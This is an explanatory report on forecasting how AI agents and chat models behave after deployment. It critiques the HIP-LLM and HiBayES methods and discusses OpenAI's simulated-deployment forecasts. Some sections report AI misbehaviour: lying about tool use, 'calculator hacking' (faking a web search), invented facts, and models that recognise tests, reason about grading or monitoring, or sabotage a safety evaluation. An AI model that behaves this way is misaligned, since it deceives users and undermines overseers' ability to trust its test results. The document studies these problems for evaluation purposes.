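1. Each subdomain's success probability has a beta prior with mean μ and strength ν, which all subdomains in a domain share. The strength is the number of imaginary tasks that the prior is worth.
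2. Both μ and ν are unknown. μ has a Beta(a, b) prior, and ν has a gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers, with parameters c and d.
3. The test results update all of these together.
4. The operational profile supplies weights for the subdomains within each domain and for the domains within the whole system. The weighted average is p.
5. The forecast for the next n tasks is the average of p^n.
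6. The assessor gives ranges for a, b, c and d instead of single values. The program repeats the calculation for many combinations and reports the lowest and highest results.

Linking the strata helps most in those with few tests. If μ were 0.9 and ν were 10 for the agent's two strata, the refund record of 8 passes in 10 would give Beta(17, 3), with a mean of 0.85 instead of 0.75 under a flat prior. The strong results on billing questions make it more plausible that the agent was unlucky with refunds. But if refunds are hard for reasons unrelated to billing, the link makes the forecast too optimistic.

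Estimating the strength of the link from data requires many subdomains per domain. The experiments used two per domain, which provide very little information about ν, so the priors largely determined the amount of sharing. Both c and d could range from 1 to 25, which allows an average strength anywhere from 1/25 of a task to 25 tasks.

The lowest result is more cautious than a forecast from a single prior, but it is the worst case only among priors of this form. The program tried 160 combinations per domain, so it may have missed the extremes. Step 5 assumes tasks arrive at random from the mix, so a run with a fixed composition would have a lower all-pass probability.

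### What the experiments with HIP-LLM found

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding benchmarks, MBPP and DS-1000, and two reading benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H. Newer models have since superseded all four. With no records of real use, the researchers set the weights in proportion to the size of each dataset, which gave the two reading benchmarks 85% of the total. The last two columns apply these weights to the reported scores:

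| Model | MBPP | DS-1000 | BoolQ | RACE-H | Weighted average | Next five all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.440 | 0.490 | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.471 | 0.420 | 0.909 | 0.552 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.450 | 0.493 | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.447 | 0.483 | 0.883 | 0.859 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The weights had the clearest effect. As the share of RACE-H questions grew, the forecast for GPT-4o fell sharply while the forecast for Sonnet 4.5 barely changed, consistent with the calculation at the start of this section. Changing the priors for μ mostly moved the estimates up or down, and changing the priors for ν mostly widened or narrowed the range.

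The researchers also tried a looser definition of success on 257 MBPP tasks, counting a task as passed if any of Sonnet 4.5's three attempts worked. The pass rate rose only from 0.471 to 0.494, or about six tasks. They conclude that the forecast is only moderately sensitive to how an assessor defines success. But the experiment tests the value of retries, and the small gain suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely to fail again on a task it had failed once. A stricter grader or a different standard of correctness could change the score much more. The 0.471 also conflicts with the main results, where Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.450 on the same benchmark.

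The forecasts for longer runs disagree more seriously with those results. For a single task, the paper reports expected success of about 0.80 to 0.87 for all four models, with Sonnet 4.5 highest and GPT-4o close behind. Calculating it from the scores and weights instead gives 0.68 for GPT-4o, far below the other three, and no more than 0.81 for any model. The priors count for as much as a few dozen test tasks at most, so they are unlikely to explain the gap if the tests contained hundreds of tasks. The paper also describes GPT-4o as second and Haiku 3.5 as last on RACE-H, although the scores put Haiku 3.5 first and GPT-4o last. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the curves are not good evidence about which model would complete a longer run.

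The paper also reports that the range between the lowest and highest forecasts widens at first as runs get longer and then shrinks, and it presents the shrinking as growing confidence. But the range shrinks only in absolute terms, while the ratio between the highest and lowest forecasts keeps growing. If p is between 0.80 and 0.82, the chance of passing all five tasks in a run is between 0.33 and 0.37. For passing all 50 tasks in a longer run, both forecasts are below 1 in 20,000, but the higher is more than three times the lower.

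### The comparison with HiBayES

A revised preprint added a comparison with three rival methods on simulated data, where the true answer is known. One was HiBayES, which Luettgau and colleagues had published earlier in 2025. It also links related groups of tasks, but it uses a single set of uninformative priors and has no explicit operational profile. The other two methods gave each subdomain a separate beta prior, flat in one and centred on the true value in the other.

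The simulated system had four subdomains and a true weighted success probability of 0.586. The researchers applied each method with the true weights, the true weights plus errors of up to 20%, and weights proportional to the number of tests. With the true weights and the smaller samples (100 to 1,000 tests per subdomain), the errors were 0.011 for HiBayES, 0.008 for separate flat priors, 0.006 for priors centred on the truth, and between 0.004 and 0.012 for HIP-LLM. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because the 90% intervals were about 0.05 to 0.07 wide.

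A more basic problem is that the comparison scores only p, the chance of passing one task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticize HiBayES for this same limitation, but they never test whether their own method predicts runs of tasks any better.

The comparison also can't show much about the value of correct weights. With the larger samples and separate flat priors, the true weights gave an estimate of 0.593 and the weights based on test counts gave 0.591, which happened to be closer to the truth. The chance of passing five tasks is about 0.07 with either. A useful test would need strata whose scores differ as much as GPT-4o's two reading scores, and a large change in their shares between test and deployment. It would also compare the forecasts with many simulated runs.

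Some of HIP-LLM's results for the larger samples are also impossible:

| Weights | Reported medians | Reported 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to test counts | 0.5860 to 0.5866 | 0.5846 to 0.5968 |
| True weights with errors | 0.5752 to 0.5764 | 0.5794 to 0.5978 |
| True weights | 0.5784 to 0.5797 | 0.5832 to 0.6024 |

The interval should run from the lowest 5% point to the highest 95% point across all the priors, so it must contain every median. In the last two rows it contains none. In the first row it contains the medians, but they are so close to the lower end that they are probably wrong too. That row contains the method's best result, an error of at most 0.0006.

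The revision that added this comparison kept the conflicting account of the longer runs. In the abstract of the first preprint, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues described the method as "more accurate" than existing approaches. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, they changed this to "more nuanced". The experiments support that weaker claim. HIP-LLM shows how a forecast depends on the weights and priors, but these results do not show that it predicts better than simpler methods.

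### Kinds of task that the test never included

Weighting cannot correct for a stratum that has no test results. Importance weighting would require dividing by zero, and Bishop and Povyakalo's bound becomes infinite, so in practice the bound doesn't rule out the system failing every task in that stratum.

Suppose 5% of deployment tasks are of an untested kind and the agent is certain to pass everything else. If it fails every task of the untested kind, p is 0.95, and the chance of passing all of the next 20 tasks is 0.95^20, or 0.36. If it passes every task of that kind, the chance is 1. The test results cannot narrow this range, however many there are. For a batch certain to contain a task of the untested kind, the lower bound on the chance of passing every task is zero.

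A flat prior for the untested kind of task gives a forecast of 0.63, but that number comes entirely from the prior. A linked model such as HIP-LLM would estimate the missing success probability from related strata. That is reasonable for refunds in a new currency, but not if the untested tasks need a tool the agent has never used.

Testing the agent on a few tasks of the missing kind would improve the forecast far more than either assumption. If the agent passed ten such tasks, the forecast would rise from 0.63 to 0.92. Before deployment, the operator should therefore sort a sample of logged requests into the existing strata and count those that fit none of them. Even if all 200 logged requests fit, a flat prior gives a 9% chance that at least one of the next 20 will not.

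### Tasks that are harder in use than in the test

Deployment tasks can also be harder than test tasks with the same label. Refund requests in a test may all include an order number, while real customers forget it, ask about two orders at once or change their minds halfway through. The success probability on refunds can then differ between test and deployment, even if refunds make up the same share of both.

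If the agent passes 98% of test tasks in every stratum, reweighting the strata does not change the forecast probability that it passes all of the next 20 tasks, which is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. If it passes only 94% of tasks in deployment, the correct probability is about 0.29.

Finer strata help if the operator can identify what makes the real tasks harder. For example, if real refund requests lack an order number more often than the test requests do, the operator can split refunds into those with and without one and weight each group by its share of real tasks. Each split leaves fewer tests per stratum, so it is worth making only where success probabilities are likely to differ between the groups.

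If the cause is unknown, the operator can still check how much a given difference would matter. Halving the odds of success, from 49 to 1 down to 24.5 to 1, lowers the success probability from 0.98 to 0.961 and the chance of passing all 20 tasks from 0.67 to 0.45. Measuring the actual difference requires deployment data, which the operator can get, for example, by grading a random sample of completed tasks in each stratum with the same scoring rule as the test. Grading only the tasks that customers complained about would make the agent look much worse than it is.

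## Forecasts compared with what happened in deployment

Once a system is in use, its operator can log the results and compare them with the forecast. A single run is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. The agent that passed 48 of 50 tests had a 36% chance of a perfect run of 20 tasks and a 5% chance of four or more failures, so either result would be consistent with the forecast. A stronger check requires many forecasts, each recorded before anyone sees the outcome, and an agreed way of scoring them.

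### Coverage, scores and baselines

The coverage of a set of prediction intervals is the share of them that contain the actual result. If a forecaster makes 20 separate 95% intervals, about 19 should contain their results, and there is only a 1.6% chance that 16 or fewer will. Coverage can't be the only criterion, because a forecast of 0 to 20 passes on 20 tasks always contains the result but is useless.

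The logarithmic score also accounts for how precise a forecast is. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. Suppose the agent passes 17 of its next 20 tasks. The averaged forecast gave this result a probability of 8.3%, so it scores 2.5. The forecast that plugged in the raw test score gave it 3.6%, so it scores 3.3. If the agent passes all 20, the raw-score forecast scores better, with 0.82 against 1.01.

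Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, so overconfidence doesn't improve their score in the long run. But this may take very many runs to show. If the averaged forecast is right, it beats the raw-score forecast by an average of only about 0.10 per run, which is smaller than the gap in either example.

A forecast's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline is a forecast that takes no work, such as assuming that a new model will fail as often as the old one did. A method that cannot beat this baseline may still be accurate, but the operator learns nothing new from it.

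### Results held back from the same test

Developers often check a forecast by hiding part of the test set. Suppose an agent passes 980 of 1,000 test tasks. A forecaster shuffles the tasks, sees 490 passes in one half, and predicts the result for the other. With a flat prior, the 95% interval for the hidden 500 is 479 to 497 passes. The hidden half also has 490 passes, so the forecast looks accurate. In deployment, customers' requests are messier, and the agent passes 94% of them, or about 470 in 500, which is well below the interval.

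The hidden half could not have revealed this problem because both halves had the same task writers, grader and set-up, so neither reflected the differences between the test and deployment. A random split can expose an arithmetic mistake, a badly chosen prior or a wrong assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks. Most of the checks on pass@k and extreme-value forecasts in earlier sections used random splits.

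Holding back the latest month of tasks, or every task from one customer, is a harder test of a forecast because the held-back tasks can differ from the rest. It still doesn't account for anything that changes at release.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts for OpenAI's models with what the models did after release. They forecast how often a reply contains a given kind of misbehaviour instead of how often a task succeeds, but the statistics are the same. The method has five steps:

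1. Pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a language model with fixed instructions grade every reply for each listed kind, and use the counts to forecast the rate after release.
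5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations.

If K of N simulated replies are bad, the forecast is (K + ½)/(N + 1). This is the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), counting bad replies instead of passes.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results cover ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as presenting invented facts as true.

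The researchers registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 had been in use for about six weeks. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the outcomes could not have influenced the forecasts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains early forecasts for the 11 kinds of disallowed content. The revised forecasts were closer than the early ones to the observed rate for eight of the 11. Harassment was an exception, with an early forecast of 46.6 per 100,000 replies, a revised forecast of 36.5 and an observed rate of 63.4.

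### How well the forecasts did

Across three releases and 20 categories, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the rates ranged from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000, a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing that invented facts are common and extremist content is rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2.

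The direction of change is a better test of the forecasts. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, made of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, was right in 7. Three of its six errors involved extremist content, which no model produced in that test, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

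For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a better logarithmic score than the assumption of no change from GPT-5.2 in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which a few common categories dominate, was slightly worse. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and the simulation forecast 198. Invented facts rose from 268 to 322, but the simulation forecast 127. Its loss to the no-change assumption on invented facts was slightly larger than its gain on lying about tools. The simulation had been ahead until Williams and colleagues discovered that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

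They emphasise that the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. Part of this advantage is automatic, because assuming no change does badly when the change is large. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. If the search detects any kind that appears at least ten times, this is good evidence that no new kind was as common as 2.86 in every 100,000 replies. A kind that common should appear about 20 times among 700,000 replies, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even with ten such kinds, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

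Only one success supports that condition. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a web search. The search found this behaviour when later applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. But calculator hacking was relatively common, so this is weak evidence that the search would find rarer behaviour.

### How much of the error was sampling noise

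Williams and colleagues published single numbers without prediction intervals, but the beta-binomial formula can supply them. They do not state how many replies they simulated for GPT-5.4. If it was one for each of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the posterior for harassment is Beta(73, 199,928), with bad replies counted first. The prediction is for the 700,000 real conversations, with one graded reply in each. All rates in the table are per 100,000 replies:

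| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | 95% prediction interval | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 10 to 23 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 7 to 17 | 13.7 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 177 to 221 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 78 to 108 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18 to 34 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 28 to 47 | 63.4 |
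| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 110 to 145 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 to 4.3 | 35.2 |

Across all 20 categories, only 11 outcomes fall inside their intervals, when about 19 should. The sample size used here is a guess that favors the forecasts. The published rates for disallowed content better fit a larger sample of about 336,000 replies, which would narrow the intervals and put one or two more outcomes just outside them.

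Sampling noise alone would produce a median error of a factor of about 1.13 for GPT-5.4. The actual median was about 1.5, the same figure that OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives for all the releases together. Noise matters most for rare categories. The forecast for mental health failures was 3.1 and the outcome was 5.2, which is within the interval despite being off by a factor of 1.7. The error for harassment is almost the same, but noise cannot plausibly explain it.

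Treating the harassment forecast as exact gives the observed count of about 444 a logarithmic score of 61, where lower is better. The beta-binomial forecast, which allows for the limited sample, scores 16. This is much better but still bad, since a correct forecast of that width would usually score about 5. The beta-binomial forecast doesn't allow for differences between the simulation and real use.

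A forecaster can use the errors of past forecasts to allow for such differences. For GPT-5.4, a range from about a third of the forecast to just over three times the forecast would have contained 18 of the 20 outcomes. The width of that range was chosen using the same 20 outcomes, so the range needs testing on later releases.

### Where the rest of the error came from

The conversations changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation did not perfectly reproduce the environment in which the model normally runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Call the resulting rate R. Then

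forecast / observed = (forecast / R) × (R / observed).

The ratio of the forecast to R reflects only the change in conversations, because the same model and simulation produced both rates. The ratio of R to the observed rate reflects only the difference in environment, because both rates come from the same kind of conversation. Sampling noise affects both ratios, and errors in opposite directions can partly cancel.

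The largest errors came mostly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8. Reweighting the task mix would not have fixed this. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used to serve real users, which they have since corrected.

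The conversations also changed over time. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, and they now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a more accurate simulation. When GPT-5.5 rewrote replies in its own conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. As a coverage check, OpenAI also plotted the range that should contain 90% of the errors if noise were the only cause, and found the errors mostly consistent with noise. But this comparison tests only the environment. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

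### Agents and public conversations

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model make up the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. At first, a model that compared a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the date of that conversation, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

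When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this environment, it misbehaved at rates similar to its rates in deployment. This result is encouraging for forecasts about agents, but the test checked the environment with an old model and did not compare a forecast for a new model with that model's later behaviour.

Researchers outside the company cannot use its private conversations, so the team also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. When comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would do better 64% of the time.

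Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this test to five models. They call the results surprisingly accurate, but a range that contains 95% of the outcomes has to run from one-eleventh of the forecast to 11 times the forecast. In the categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Old chats contain few tasks of that kind, so an operator should not rely on them to forecast an agent's behaviour.

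### Models that recognise tests

A test also differs from deployment if the system recognises the test and behaves differently. Suppose an agent fails 1 task in 100 in normal use but only 1 in 200 when it suspects a test. If it recognises every test task, the test results imply a 61% chance of passing all of the next 100 real tasks, when the true chance is 37%. More testing of this kind makes the operator more confident in the 61% estimate without correcting it.

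Williams and colleagues measured recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether each record came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any reasoning about how people would grade or monitor it:

| Source of the tasks | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about grading or monitoring |
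|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, coding | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column shows that conventional tests are easy to recognise, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, but not that the model behaves differently on them. Williams and colleagues therefore had a monitor rate, from 0 to 100, how much reasoning about grading or monitoring affected the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 on the scheming tests and 72.7 on the cheating tests, but only 9.5 on SWE-Bench and 0.25 on AIME. This suggests that recognition is a serious problem for forecasts of misbehaviour but a small one for forecasts of success at mathematics.

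The 26.8% figure depends heavily on one set of tasks. More than half of the scheming samples came from a set that tested whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation, and the model mentioned an alignment test in 44% of those samples. It never mentioned one in eight of the 15 sets. An average over several sets can therefore hide that one of them is compromised.

The simulated conversations were much closer to real ones on all three measures, but not identical. Explicit mentions of an alignment test were 2.6 times as common in real use (roughly 54 versus 21 in samples of about 300,000), a difference too large to be noise. A commenter in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspicious and are more common in real use.

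OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The card also lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results. If Astra recognises simulations more often than Sol does, the true difference could be smaller.

### Passing a test and succeeding in use

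For task success, the best evidence concerns the scoring rule. In 2026, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written fixes for issues from SWE-Bench-Verified, without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had accepted. Some rejected fixes were only untidy, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

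This difference has a large effect on the chance of several successes in a row. Suppose an agent passes the automatic tests on 96% of issues, and maintainers accept half of those fixes. The chance that five fixes in a row pass the tests is 82%, but the chance that maintainers accept all five is about 2.5%. The agents in the review dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, without feedback, so a newer agent that can respond to comments would probably do better. Its operator would still need maintainers to grade a sample of its fixes, because automatic tests can't show how often maintainers would disagree with the results.

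Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. This seems to have been much less common in the maintainers' review. They looked at failed fixes for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one.

### Forecasts that every task will pass

None of these studies compared an all-pass forecast with real runs of an AI system. Jones and colleagues came closest by forecasting whether at least one bad output would occur, but they checked these forecasts on generated queries. Fader and Hardie checked their subscriber forecast against real renewals, but this does not show whether AI agents meet their model's assumptions.

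The errors in OpenAI's forecast rates show how far wrong a forecast of the chance of seeing no bad replies could be. If replies are independent, the forecast rate of harassment implies a 69% chance that 1,000 replies contain none, while the observed rate implies 53%. For calculator hacking, the forecast rate implies an 84% chance that 10,000 replies contain none, while the observed rate implies 3%. OpenAI could also check whether replies are independent by dividing its real conversations into blocks by user or by day and counting the blocks without a bad reply.

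An operator with only one agent would find it much harder to check such a forecast. Distinguishing a 0.364 chance of a perfect batch of 20 tasks from a 0.442 chance takes about 150 batches, each from a different agent with a similar test record. Batches from a single agent all have the same success rate θ, so the fraction that are perfect approaches θ^20, which may be far from 0.364 even if the forecast was sound. For the agent that passed 48 of 50 tests, the 95% prediction interval is 2 to 40 perfect batches out of 50, so most results would be consistent with the forecast.
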